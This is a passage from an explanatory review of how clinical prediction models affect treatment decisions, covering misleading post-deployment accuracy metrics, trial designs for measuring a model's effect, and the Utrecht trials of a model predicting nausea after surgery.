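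Cancer teams often make treatment decisions together, so Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026), in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, simulated these meetings. The study included 28 clinicians at four hospitals in Denmark and Norway, and those at each hospital discussed the records of the same 24 past patients. A model called AID-SURG had sorted the patients into four groups by their risk of dying within a year of surgery. Depending on the meeting, the team saw ordinary notes or a structured summary, with or without the model's risk group. The team then assigned its own risk group and suggested a treatment.

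The researchers found no significant overall shift in the risk groups. The model put 33% of patients in the highest-risk group and the teams put 29% there, though individual patients moved between groups. According to the paper's list of decisions, the teams disagreed with the model in 12 of the 48 decisions made with its risk group on the screen and in 7 of the 48 made without it. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the teams simply copied the model.

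The same list suggests that the hospital mattered more than the display for some treatment choices. For two of the patients, all four teams agreed with the model on the risk group, but two hospitals suggested surgery and the other two suggested immunotherapy. The same two hospitals suggested immunotherapy both times, although their displays differed between the two patients. In the terms of the 2-Step Agent, the teams agreed on the prognosis but appear to have held different beliefs about the treatments.

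One discussion shows how a team can misread a prediction of surgical risk. A woman's tumour was bleeding constantly, and her anaemia and poor physical condition put her in the highest-risk group. Many in the team began to question whether to operate, until a surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Most of the team then changed their minds, because removing the tumour would stop the bleeding that was making her so ill. The model predicts the risk after surgery, which the team needed to compare with the risk of leaving the tumour in place. In interviews, some clinicians worried that the model would lead to undertreatment of high-risk patients, or that staff would question it less after using it every day. A simulation with six patients per meeting cannot test whether daily use would have that effect.

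### What makes clinicians follow a prediction

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is the largest summary of such experiments. It reviews 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians, that tested what changes how clinicians use AI. Four factors came up most often.

- **Expertise.** Of the 17 results on performance, 9 showed similar gains for experts and non-experts, 6 showed larger gains for non-experts, and 2 showed larger gains for experts. Experts agreed with the AI less often in 5 of 10 studies, and the other 5 found no clear relationship.
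- **Explanations.** Showing clinicians the reasons for the AI's output improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.
- **Whether the AI is right.** Wrong advice usually lowered performance. Clinicians followed it less often than correct advice, and experts and more self-confident clinicians resisted it better.
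- **Attitudes to AI.** Clinicians who trusted AI less from the start usually accepted its advice less often. In two studies, sceptics accepted advice more often when researchers told them that it came from a person.

The pattern for experts fits a simple account in which clinicians with better judgement give less weight to advice. Jackson and colleagues think this may be reasonable, since experts have the least to gain from AI, but they caution that it holds for groups and that individual clinicians often could not tell which recommendations were wrong. They therefore recommend that researchers aim for "appropriate trust", in which clinicians rely on a system only as much as its performance justifies.

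Trusting the AI appropriately would not correct the errors that concern Nyberg and colleagues, because those errors can arise even when the forecast is perfectly reliable. The review covers clinicians' attitudes toward the AI and their own ability, not their beliefs about how doctors treated the patients in the training data.

The studies also cover a narrow range of tasks. Of the 45, 36 were about diagnosis and only 3 about prescribing, and 29 used images or video. Only two took place in real clinical settings. In the only study that followed clinicians over time, their adherence to guidelines rose steadily during two weeks with the AI. No study gave clinicians feedback on their performance with the AI, although a doctor on a real ward may see how the patients fare.

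### Beliefs about treatment, before and after a prediction

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which researchers asked clinicians, before and after showing them a model's prediction, how the patients in the model's training data were treated or how well a treatment works. The harm in the 2-Step Agent depends on these two beliefs. The simulations by Nyberg and colleagues show what would follow if clinicians updated their beliefs rationally, but it seems nobody has yet tested whether clinicians make this inference at all.

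The nearest experiment used published evidence instead of a model. *The Evidence Effect* tested Austrian physicians' beliefs about CT screening for lung cancer before and after they read a fact box, a short numerical summary of benefits and harms. Among the 55 physicians who had not recommended screening, estimates of positive scans, follow-up procedures and lung cancer deaths with screening moved significantly closer to the evidence. Among the 28 who had recommended it, these estimates did not move significantly closer. This may be because physicians resist evidence about a practice they favour, but the second group was also about half the size, which made a significant result less likely. The median estimate of deaths without screening moved to 32 per 1,000 in both groups.

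If clinicians do resist unwelcome evidence, they could learn much more slowly. *Modeling surgeon belief updating under bias* simulated surgeons who read ten trials in a row that favoured one type of shoulder replacement over another. A surgeon who began 90% sure that the other type was better ended about 25% sure if they updated without bias, and 64% sure if they gave less weight to trials that contradicted their belief. The simulation shows how much such a bias would matter, but not how common it is.

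The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. The physicians in Hussain and colleagues' study completed 12 cases in 30 to 45 minutes, and the cases could come from the hypothetical chemotherapy hospital in the earlier sections. Researchers would first tell clinicians that each unit of the drug probably adds about a month of life, but that this is uncertain, and ask how long 20 similar patients would live on 10 units and on 20 units. Everyone would then see the same forecast of 9.5 months for an 80 kg patient. One randomly chosen group would learn that past patients of this weight had received 5.5 units on average, and another that they had received 12. Everyone would then answer the questions again and choose a dose.

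By the earlier calculations, a Bayesian would choose 20 units in the first group and 10 in the second. If clinicians in both groups chose the same dose, they would be ignoring past treatment when they read a forecast, and a note about past doses on the screen would not help them. A third group, with no information about past doses, could say what they assumed those doses were, before and after seeing the forecast. Their answers would show whether clinicians revise that assumption when a forecast surprises them, as a Bayesian would, or attribute the surprise only to the drug or the patient.

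## Measuring the effect once the model is in use

In their 2025 paper on self-fulfilling prophecies, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a prediction model's AUC can rise after deployment while the model harms patients, and fall while it helps them. The common advice to keep measuring a model's accuracy after deployment and treat a fall as a warning can therefore mislead hospitals.

In their main example, a cancer centre has been giving palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to keep treating the patients most likely to survive six months, and researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though they are the ones it helps, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The figures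 below are illustrative.

| | Share of patients | Predicted survival | Survival before (all treated) | Survival after (only slow-growing treated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 50% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| All patients | 100% | 55% | 55% | 45% |
| AUC of the model | | | 0.65 | 0.75 |

After deployment, ten more patients in every hundred die within six months, yet the model appears to perform better, with its AUC rising from 0.65 to 0.75. The AUC is the share of pairs of a survivor and a patient who died in which the survivor had the higher prediction, counting ties as half. Before deployment, the survivor had the higher prediction in 42% of pairs and the two were tied in 45%. Afterwards, the figures are 57% and 37%. Withholding treatment has widened the survival gap between the two groups, which makes patients easier to rank.

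### When a rising AUC means harm

The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a model that uses one yes-or-no characteristic, such as fast or slow growth. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC can change only if that group's outcomes move closer to or further from the other group's. Whether a change in the AUC is good depends on which group's treatment changed.

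| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row, and a new preventive drug belongs in the last. Suppose that before the model was introduced nobody took the drug, and that half the patients had a 40% risk of a heart attack and half had a 10% risk. Doctors now give the drug to the high-risk half, which cuts their risk to 20%. Heart attacks fall from 25 to 15 per 100 patients, and the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If a hospital switched the model off because of its lower AUC, heart attacks would return to 25 per 100 patients.

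If doctors treat only patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment helps every group at least a little, the AUC cannot fall after deployment, however accurate or inaccurate the model was before. In numerical experiments with ordinary treatment effect sizes, the researchers found harmful models whose AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1.

Few hospitals could use the table directly, because their doctors treated some patients and not others before they had the model. The table also relies on doctors following the threshold, but a survival forecast may lead a clinician either to treat or not to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using it only to judge a model that a hospital has already deployed without proper evaluation.

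### What calibration can and cannot show

In the radiotherapy example, calibration does get worse after deployment. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. Suppose a model was calibrated before deployment and doctors now treat one group and not the other. The same paper proves that the model stays calibrated only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. This is because a calibrated prediction equals the group's outcome rate under the old treatment. If the prediction is still calibrated after deployment, it also equals the rate under the new treatment, so the two rates are the same. The researchers conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

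That conclusion holds only for the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the cancer centre had instead stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours, who gain nothing from it in this example. This is the best policy available to the centre. Half the patients would have escaped the side effects, while survival would have stayed at 70% and 40%, so the model would have remained perfectly calibrated with an AUC of 0.65. The result also depends on having only two groups. In a larger model, patients of different kinds can share a prediction, and if some do better after deployment and others worse, the changes can cancel out.

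If the model loses its calibration, something has changed, but the size of the error does not show whether patients are better or worse off. In both examples, a group with a predicted rate of 40% has an observed rate of 20%. In the first, half of the expected survivors died, and in the second, the drug prevented half of the expected heart attacks. Knowing which outcome the model predicts is enough to tell these cases apart, but not to tell whether the model caused the change, since a new drug, a different mix of patients or a staff shortage could produce the same gap.

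In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts that a ward patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours, and clinicians prevent it by giving fluids and hydrocortisone. Because the low blood pressure never occurs, the model appears to overestimate risk, and clinicians may stop trusting it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how consistently clinicians act on the predictions. If they nearly always do, a fall in accuracy may be a sign that the model is working.

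Retraining on the new data can make matters worse. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a model gives a 9% chance of survival to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital does not offer ECMO to anyone below 10%. Such patients die without it. When developers retrain the model on these deaths, the prediction drops to 0%. Even if ECMO improves, the hospital cannot learn this from its own transplant patients, because none of them receive it.

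Regulators have mostly focused on accuracy. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration's plans for monitoring AI software seem to centre on predictive performance, and a reflection paper from the European Medicines Agency recommends monitoring only that.

### Comparing hospitals with and without the model

A hospital could track deaths instead of accuracy and compare the years before and after deployment, but outcomes can change for reasons unrelated to the model. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, which tested alerts for patients with acute kidney injury, was planned to include a comparison with past outcome rates. The rate was 16.8% among earlier patients who would have qualified for the trial and 26.8% in the control group, which received usual care during the COVID-19 pandemic. Without a control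 group, a hospital would have seen outcomes worsen by ten percentage points after it switched the alerts on.

Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, describe a subtler problem from their own work on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. They ran a randomised trial and then a before-and-after study in the same department. Of the 42 senior anaesthetists in the second study, 34 had taken part in the trial and received its results. Knowing those results may have changed their prescribing, regardless of any effect of the model itself.

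The usual way to measure the effect is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns groups of clinicians to have access to the model or not. Comparing patients between the two arms estimates the effect of access, including every way in which clinicians misread, ignore or overuse the model. Kappen and colleagues add that the model should be compared with usual care, because doctors without a model already choose whom to treat with some skill.

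Cluster trials are expensive, but if researchers have already run a randomised trial of the treatment itself, a hospital can use its data to rule out some bad policies in advance. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam and colleagues explain that this can be done by averaging the outcomes of trial patients whose randomly assigned treatment matches what the policy would have chosen. In a radiotherapy trial with the survival rates above, the policy "treat only slow-growing tumours" would match treated patients with slow-growing tumours and untreated patients with fast-growing ones. Their average survival is 45%, the same as if nobody had radiotherapy. The policy "treat only fast-growing tumours" gives 55%, the same as treating everyone. This calculation would have exposed the cancer centre's mistake before it deployed the model. But it assumes that doctors follow the policy exactly,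 so it cannot predict the effect of a forecast that each clinician interprets in their own way.

### Patients, clinicians or wards

The cheapest design randomises patients, so each clinician sees the forecast for some patients but not others. This works only if clinicians treat patients without a forecast as they would if the model did not exist.

A trial that randomises individual patients can miss a model's effect if seeing a forecast changes how a clinician treats later patients. In the earlier example, clinician C thought less of the drug after one low forecast and gave 10 units instead of 20. Suppose that C's next patients also weigh about 80 kg and that the hospital randomises them individually to have a forecast shown or not. C gives all of them 10 units, so the trial finds no difference in dose or survival. If the drug really adds a month of life per unit, patients in both groups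 have lost ten months because of the model. Randomising clinicians instead would show the loss, because it would compare C's patients with those of colleagues who had never seen a forecast.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 took into account that people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm. The paper separates four effects, each a comparison at the same point in time.

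| Effect | Clinicians compared |
|---|---|
| Global | Those who have always had the model, and those who have never had it |
| Immediate | Those seeing it for the first time, and those who have never had it |
| Habituation | Those who have always had it, and those seeing it for the first time |
| Skilling | Those who have just lost it, and those who have never had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If the model does harm at first and helps later, clinicians need practice before they use it on real patients. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, clinicians may be relying on it too much or ignoring it, and the researchers suggest interviews to find out which. They see the skilling effect mainly as a way to detect the loss of skills. For a survival forecast, it would also detect changed beliefs about a drug, since clinician C would keep the same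 opinion of the drug after the model was removed.

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. It randomly assigns some clinicians to have the model throughout, some never to have it, and some to start and some to stop using it at various dates. A trial that randomises each decision cannot separate the effects without further assumptions, and it can get the global effect wrong. In one of their scenarios, clinicians agree with the model's recommendations more often when they have used it for more of their recent decisions. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, seeing a recommendation immediately raises agreement by 10 percentage points, and constant exposure raises it by another 20. In long-term routine use, the model would increase the share of correct decisions by 18 points. A trial that showed recommendations for a random half of decisions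 would measure an increase of only 12 points, because its clinicians would never fully get used to the model. In a scenario where clinicians start to ignore a model after seeing its mistakes, randomising each decision overstates the benefit.

The double wedge needs many clinicians. In the first scenario, it estimated the global effect more precisely than randomising each decision only when there were more than about 175 clinicians if habituation was strong, 833 if it was moderate and 3,678 if it was weak. When there are few clinicians, the authors suggest randomising each one to have the model or not, which measures the global effect but not the other three effects.

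Randomising clinicians instead of patients also requires more patients, because one doctor's patients tend to have similar treatment and outcomes. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ,

where n is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between outcomes of patients with the same clinician. With 50 patients each and a correlation of only 0.02, the trial needs almost twice as many patients.

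The evidence on how much clinicians apply what they learn from a model to control patients is mixed. In the kidney injury trial, which randomised patients, the alerts' effect did not shrink significantly as hospitals used them for longer or as clinicians saw more of them. These checks could miss clinicians who learned the lesson from their first alert or two. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers 234 articles about mental health trials, reports that typically about one in eight people in the control group received the treatment under test. It found little evidence that effects differed in size between trials that randomised clusters and trials that randomised individuals. Neither source concerns forecasts from which a clinician might draw conclusions about a drug. An alert to stop a particular drug gives explicit advice, which a clinician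 can choose whether to apply to the next patient, but a changed estimate of a drug's effect would influence every later prescription.

Sometimes even the clinician is too small a unit of randomisation, because colleagues discuss a new tool and influence each other's opinion of it. Also, if the model prompts more transfers to intensive care, fewer beds are left for other clinicians' patients. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising by ward or site in such cases. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) more generally recommends matching the unit of randomisation to how participants affect each other. It also warns that people in the control group may use AI tools without permission.

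A hospital can measure how much clinicians carry over from patients with a tool to patients without it by randomising twice. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) did this with a chatbot that patients could use after booking an appointment. The study first randomised physicians to an exposed or unexposed group, then gave the chatbot to a random half of the exposed physicians' patients and to none of the unexposed physicians' patients. Comparing the two halves measures the chatbot's direct effect. Comparing the exposed physicians' patients who did not get the chatbot with the unexposed physicians' patients measures the carry-over.

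Suppose that the tool is a forecast instead of the chatbot. Clinicians who have never seen the model give the higher dose to 60% of patients. Clinicians who have seen it give the higher dose to 40% of patients without a forecast and 35% of patients with one. The direct effect is a fall of 5 percentage points, which is all that a trial randomising only patients would have reported. The carry-over is a fall of 20 points, and the full effect of introducing the model is a fall of 25 points.

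### Decisions, beliefs and outcomes

Kappen and colleagues advise measuring both clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes, because the model in their own first trial changed prescribing without reducing nausea. The two effects need very different sample sizes. Suppose a model raises the share of patients who get a drug from 40% to 60%, and the drug lowers the risk of death by five percentage points in those additional patients. The overall death rate then falls by one percentage point (20% × 5), say from 10% to 9%. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, a trial that randomises individuals needs about 95 patients per group to detect the change in prescribing and about 13,500 to detect the change in deaths. A trial with 500 patients per group would almost certainly detect the change in prescribing but would be unlikely to detect the change in deaths.

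An unchanged prescribing rate does not prove that the model had no effect. If the model affects patients only through treatment, then

change in outcome = (share who gain the drug × its benefit for them) − (share who lose the drug × its benefit for them).

Suppose that 10% of patients now get a drug they would not have had before, and that it lowers their risk of death by one percentage point. Another 10% no longer get the drug, though it would have lowered their risk by six points. The prescribing rate does not change, but deaths rise by half a percentage point. This could happen if a forecast leads some clinicians to treat frail patients more aggressively and others to withhold treatment from patients who would have responded well, as the two oncologists with opposite views of a two-month forecast might.

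Researchers can't tell which individual patients gained or lost the drug because of the model, but they can look for shifts within groups of patients. Kappen and colleagues recommend analysing the effect by predicted risk, so the software has to record a prediction for control patients too, without displaying it. The hospital must also collect every input for control patients, including any expensive or invasive test that the model uses.

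In trials of prediction models, it matters why clinicians change their decisions, because Nyberg and colleagues showed that a single misaligned prior can be enough to make a model harmful. If only some clinicians have that prior, the trial's average effect will combine results from their patients with everyone else's. Before the trial, researchers could use the elicitation methods described earlier to ask clinicians in both groups what they believe about how well the drug works and how doctors treated the patients in the training data. They could then compare the model's effect between clinicians with accurate and inaccurate answers. Asking again at the end would show whether the forecasts changed those beliefs. The questions may themselves make clinicians think harder about past treatment, so it would be sensible to ask only a random half of each group.

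Trials should also record side effects and what patients wanted. *From algorithms to action* points out that two patients with the same predicted survival may choose different treatments because one cares more about avoiding discomfort. If using a model leads to slightly shorter survival but much less suffering, that may be the outcome some patients would have chosen.

### Separating the training from the tool

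Hospitals usually introduce a model together with some training, and we cannot tell from a trial that compares "model and training" with "neither" which of the two made a difference. This matters in the earlier example of the perfectly calibrated model, where the clinician withheld a helpful treatment after an accurate forecast unless they knew the true average past dose. The expected outcomes for a patient with x = 1 are below, and higher numbers are better.

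| | No model | Model |
|---|---|---|
| No training about past doses | 2 | 1 |
| Training about past doses | 2 | 2 |

A trial that compared the top left cell with the bottom right cell would find no effect, and the hospital might conclude that the model is harmless. If another hospital read that result and installed the model without the training, it would harm its patients.

To fill all four cells, researchers need to randomise twice. They first randomise which wards receive training about how past patients were treated, then which clinicians within each ward see the forecast. They can then estimate the model's effect separately in trained and untrained wards, and the difference between the two estimates is the part of the effect that depends on training. It makes sense to randomise training by ward because staff share what they learn. If staff also discuss the forecasts, the model will have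 some influence on clinicians who don't see them, and researchers will have to randomise whole wards in both rounds, which requires more wards.

### When the model changes

A large trial takes years, and developers may want to update the model before the trial ends. The 2026 guidelines recommend fixing the version throughout the trial. A hospital that does so may end up with evidence about a model it no longer wants to use.

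Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, work out what an old trial can still show about a new model. They have in mind systems with a small number of possible outputs, such as an alert or no alert. Their method gives a lower and an upper bound for the average outcome under the new model, and rests on these assumptions:

- The original trial assigned models to clinicians at random, and a model affects a patient only through its output and its general performance, which influences how far clinicians trust it.
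- For a given output, a better-performing model never leads to worse outcomes. An alert from a reliable system does at least as much good as the same alert from a system that often raises false alarms.
- One output is neutral. When the model raises no alert, clinicians act as they would without a model, however good it is.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum, such as 0% and 100% survival.

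The next step is to determine, for each kind of patient, whether the new model would raise an alert. If it would not, the outcomes of similar trial patients without an alert apply, including those in the control group. If it would, the outcomes of similar patients for whom a less accurate model in the trial raised an alert are a lower bound, and the outcomes with a more accurate model that raised the same alert are an upper bound. If no model in the trial raised an alert for such patients, there are no data on their outcomes after an alert, and the method has to allow for anything between the worst and the best possible outcome.

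Chen and Oberst demonstrate this with a simulated trial of 5,000 patients, split equally into four groups with a 90%, 70%, 60% or 50% chance of developing a disease. An alert raises survival by about 50 percentage points in the three lower-risk groups, but by only about 10 in the 90% group, because clinicians are already watching those patients closely. Alerts from more accurate models help slightly more. The trial compares two models with a control group, and its results are used to decide which of two other models that it didn't test should be deployed. The survival rates and bounds in the table are calculated from the simulation's settings and leave out sampling error.

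| Model | Raises alerts for groups with a disease risk of | Accuracy | Survival | Bounds from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | 30% | – |
| Trial model 1 | 70% | 42.5% | 44% | – |
| Trial model 2 | 60% and 50% | 37.5% | 57% | – |
| New model 1 | 70%, 60% and 50% | 47.5% | 71% | 70–83% |
| New model 2 | 90% and 70% | 62.5% | 48% | 36–63% |

New model 2 is by far the most accurate, but far more patients survive with new model 1, even though most of its predictions are wrong. New model 2 is more accurate because it flags the patients who are most likely to fall ill, but an alert does little for them. The trial data are enough to choose new model 1 over new model 2 without another trial, because the lowest plausible survival with new model 1 is above the highest plausible survival with new model 2. The bounds for new model 2 are wide mainly because neither model in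 the trial raised alerts for the group at highest risk.

The authors therefore recommend testing several models in the original trial that raise alerts for different kinds of patients. Researchers can then also check the assumptions. If two models raise the same alerts for some patients, and those patients do worse with the better-performing model, the assumption about trust is false. The same comparison for patients without an alert tests whether the absence of an alert is neutral. Passing these tests does not prove that the assumptions hold for future models.

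*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test a new version of a model with fewer new patients when clinicians reliably follow the model. The method reuses the old trial's data for patients whom both versions classify as high-risk, and recruits new patients mainly where only the new version does. In simulated breast cancer screening studies, this cut recruitment by 46.6%. The reduction depends on how far the models agree. Among the 5% of patients whom a new model rated most at risk, an older one had also flagged between 2.5% and 64.8%, with the lowest figure for an older model trained to predict something else. The method requires similar patients, outcomes and care in both trials. It also assumes that patients with the same prediction get the same treatment whichever model made it, so it doesn't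 account for clinicians trusting one model more than the other.

Chen and Oberst's assumption about trust may be too optimistic. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, a follow-up that Oberst also worked on, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) argue that the assumption is likely to fail outside a narrow range of settings, because clinicians who trust a model more will also follow it more often when it is wrong. They instead assume that better performance helps when the prediction is correct and hurts when it is not, and that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. In five simulations based on data about bail decisions, their bounds on the model's effect were narrower than those from the earlier method. In one, which evaluated a retrained model, the width shrank from 0.36 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to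 1.

The newer method is most useful for diagnosis. It requires the correct prediction for each patient and assumes that the prediction shown does not affect which one is correct. For example, what the software displays does not change whether a bone is fractured. A survival forecast violates this assumption because it can change the treatment and therefore how long the patient survives. It may also violate the method's other assumption, since a correct forecast led the clinician in the calibration example to do worse.

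Retraining also makes forecasts of this kind harder to interpret, because the same number can mean something different after an update. In the 2-Step Agent's hypothetical hospital, the original model predicts 16 months for an 80 kg patient, based on past patients who received 12 units. Suppose doctors then reduce the dose to 10 units and the developers retrain the model on the new patients. It now predicts 14 months. A clinician who still believes that past patients received 12 units will conclude that each unit adds 0.83 months instead of 1, although the drug has not changed. A note about past doses beside the forecast would prevent this error only if the hospital revised it each time the developers retrained the model.

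## Trials that gave clinicians a risk estimate or alert

Hospitals have put few prediction models through trials of this kind. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to the end of May 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, they note that many AI models do well on old patient records, but few have been deployed and tested for their effect on care.

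In several trials, clinicians received a risk estimate or a warning and had to work out the treatment themselves. Clinicians usually change what they do, but patients fare no better. This may be because the treatment doesn't work, because clinicians change too little for it to matter, or because they are so used to alerts that they ignore them. The trial may also be too small to detect a benefit. Clinicians may also misjudge what the treatment will achieve, as the simulated clinicians in the 2-Step Agent do when their priors are misaligned. How well researchers can distinguish these explanations depends on what they recorded.

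### Predicted risk of nausea after surgery

The most fully documented trial took place at the University Medical Center Utrecht, where Kappen and colleagues tested a model that predicts nausea and vomiting in the 24 hours after surgery. Between March 2006 and December 2007 they randomised 79 anaesthetists to see each patient's predicted risk or not. The risk stayed on the screen throughout the operation, with no treatment recommendation. Anaesthetists could give any of three preventive drugs (ondansetron, droperidol and dexamethasone) or deliver the anaesthetic into a vein instead of as a gas. Those who saw the predictions also attended teaching sessions about the model and the drugs, and after a year they were emailed the number of their own patients who had been sick. The analysis excluded anaesthetists with fewer than 50 patients, leaving 57 anaesthetists and 11,613 patients.

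Nausea or vomiting occurred in 41% of patients whose anaesthetist saw the forecast and in 43% of the others. The odds ratio was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.10), so the data are compatible with a small benefit or a small harm. Anaesthetists who saw the forecast did prescribe more preventive treatment. The averages below, calculated from the published percentages, show a smaller increase than the rate ratio of 2.0 (1.6 to 2.4) from the researchers' regression. That ratio does not describe the average patient, because the regression lets the effect vary with predicted risk. Each row except the last covers a tenth of the patients.

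| Predicted risk | Preventive treatments per patient, no forecast | With forecast | Nausea or vomiting, no forecast | With forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
| 37–42% | 0.64 | 0.74 | 45% | 43% |
| 52–59% | 0.91 | 1.21 | 64% | 58% |
| 59–81% | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |
| All patients | 0.66 | 0.75 | 43% | 41% |

Anaesthetists who saw the forecasts gave more treatments to high-risk patients and slightly fewer to low-risk patients, an average increase of only 0.09 treatments per patient. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that each drug prevents a quarter of cases and that the forecasts would cut nausea from 30% to 20% of patients. If each drug does prevent a quarter of cases, 0.09 extra treatments per patient would reduce nausea by about one percentage point. A trial would need more than 30,000 patients per group to detect that reliably, even without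 the correction for patients who share an anaesthetist. The small change in behaviour is therefore enough to explain the overall result. Anaesthetists without the forecasts already gave four times as many treatments to the highest-risk tenth of patients as to the lowest-risk tenth, so the model had limited room to improve on their judgement.

The patients at highest risk offer a better test of whether the drugs worked, because their treatment changed most. In the top fifth by predicted risk, patients whose anaesthetists had forecasts received an average of 0.4 more treatments. If each treatment prevents a quarter of cases, nausea should have fallen from 67% to about 59%. It fell to 63%, with a margin of error of nearly five points either way, so the drugs may have worked as well as in earlier trials or not at all. Kappen and colleagues conclude that they could not separate the effects of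 weak predictions (the model's AUC was 0.68), too little extra prescribing and drugs that were less effective than expected.

### What the anaesthetists believed

The Utrecht researchers also asked the anaesthetists about their decisions, which is rare. They interviewed eight at the end of the trial and then surveyed all 57, of whom 53 replied (Kappen, van Loon and colleagues, 2016, *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*).

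The anaesthetists interviewed disagreed sharply about the drugs. One senior anaesthetist would not give dexamethasone preventively, believing it had too many side effects and probably did not work that well. Another always gave it to patients who were regularly sick after surgery, and found that it worked very well with few side effects. The same 60% forecast would give the second anaesthetist a stronger reason to use the drug than it would give the first. Some others were reluctant to use dexamethasone or droperidol but could not explain why.

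One anaesthetist also concluded from experience during the trial that giving more preventive treatment was getting them nowhere. After receiving feedback on patients' outcomes, this doctor recalled giving more of it, "and it did not change a thing". Such disappointment may come from what the predicted risk represents rather than from the drugs. The model's seven inputs include the type of anaesthetic but none of the three drugs. The researchers checked its calibration on patients whose anaesthetists could not see the forecasts, and more than half of those anaesthetists' patients received at least one preventive treatment. The predicted risk is therefore closer to the risk under current care than to the risk without treatment.

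Suppose a 60% forecast is based on patients who each received one drug, and each drug prevents a quarter of cases. Those patients' risk would have been 80% without treatment. An anaesthetist who takes 60% to be the untreated risk will expect one drug to lower it to 45%. In fact, one drug will only bring the risk down to 60%, and reaching 45% will take a second. A resident who saw the forecasts did describe a drug's effect much as that anaesthetist would, as lowering the risk from 60% to 40%. But nobody asked the anaesthetists what treatment they thought the forecast assumed, so we cannot tell how many made this mistake or whether it changed their prescribing.

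The survey is a weak test of whether beliefs about the drugs mattered. Anaesthetists who had seen the forecasts had a more favourable attitude to preventing nausea, but those with more favourable attitudes did not prescribe more, and their patients were not sick less often. However, the attitude score combined several things, including how much nausea bothers patients and how doctors identify those at risk, and the researchers measured it only once, after the trial.

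The researchers attribute this to what anaesthetists paid attention to. Most of those interviewed saw nausea as a side effect of anaesthesia and less important than serious complications. They decided on prevention by intuition, and those who had seen the forecasts could not say how they had used them. One had used the forecasts for a while and then stopped without knowing why. Several objected that the model did not weigh a drug's benefit against its risks for a patient with other illnesses.

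### Adding a recommendation

The Utrecht department then displayed a suggested treatment beside the predicted risk and compared patients before and after the change. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) covers 1,483 patients who stayed in hospital after planned surgery. Anaesthetists gave patients at greater risk an average of 0.5 more drugs each (0.4 to 0.6), and this time fewer patients had nausea. The odds ratio for nausea was 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) overall and 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72) for high-risk patients.

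Kappen and colleagues take this as evidence that a directive format, which includes a recommendation, works better than an assistive one, which shows only the risk. It may, but the extra drugs don't easily explain the size of the improvement. An odds ratio of 0.45 would lower a 60% risk to 40%. An average of half an extra drug per patient, with each drug preventing a quarter of cases, would lower it only to about 52%. In the randomised trial, the tenth of patients at highest risk also received 0.5 more treatments each, and their nausea rate barely changed. Some of the later improvement may have come from better matching of drugs to patients, or from changes over time, such as anaesthetists having learned the first trial's results.

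*Automated feedback modestly improves perioperative treatment adherence of postoperative nausea and vomiting*, a larger observational study, followed 57,401 patients at a teaching hospital from 2015 to 2017. Anaesthesia staff received emails about nausea among their own patients and, later, daily emails recommending preventive drugs. The study reported a modest improvement in how closely their prescribing followed treatment recommendations.

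### Alerts for acute kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt fall in kidney function, which hospital staff usually detect by a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. It causes no symptoms at first, and doctors often miss it. An alert for it reports a test result that has already come back, so clinicians don't have to guess how past patients were treated, as they do with a survival forecast. They still have to judge what would help the patient, and an alert that only names the condition gives them no guidance on that.

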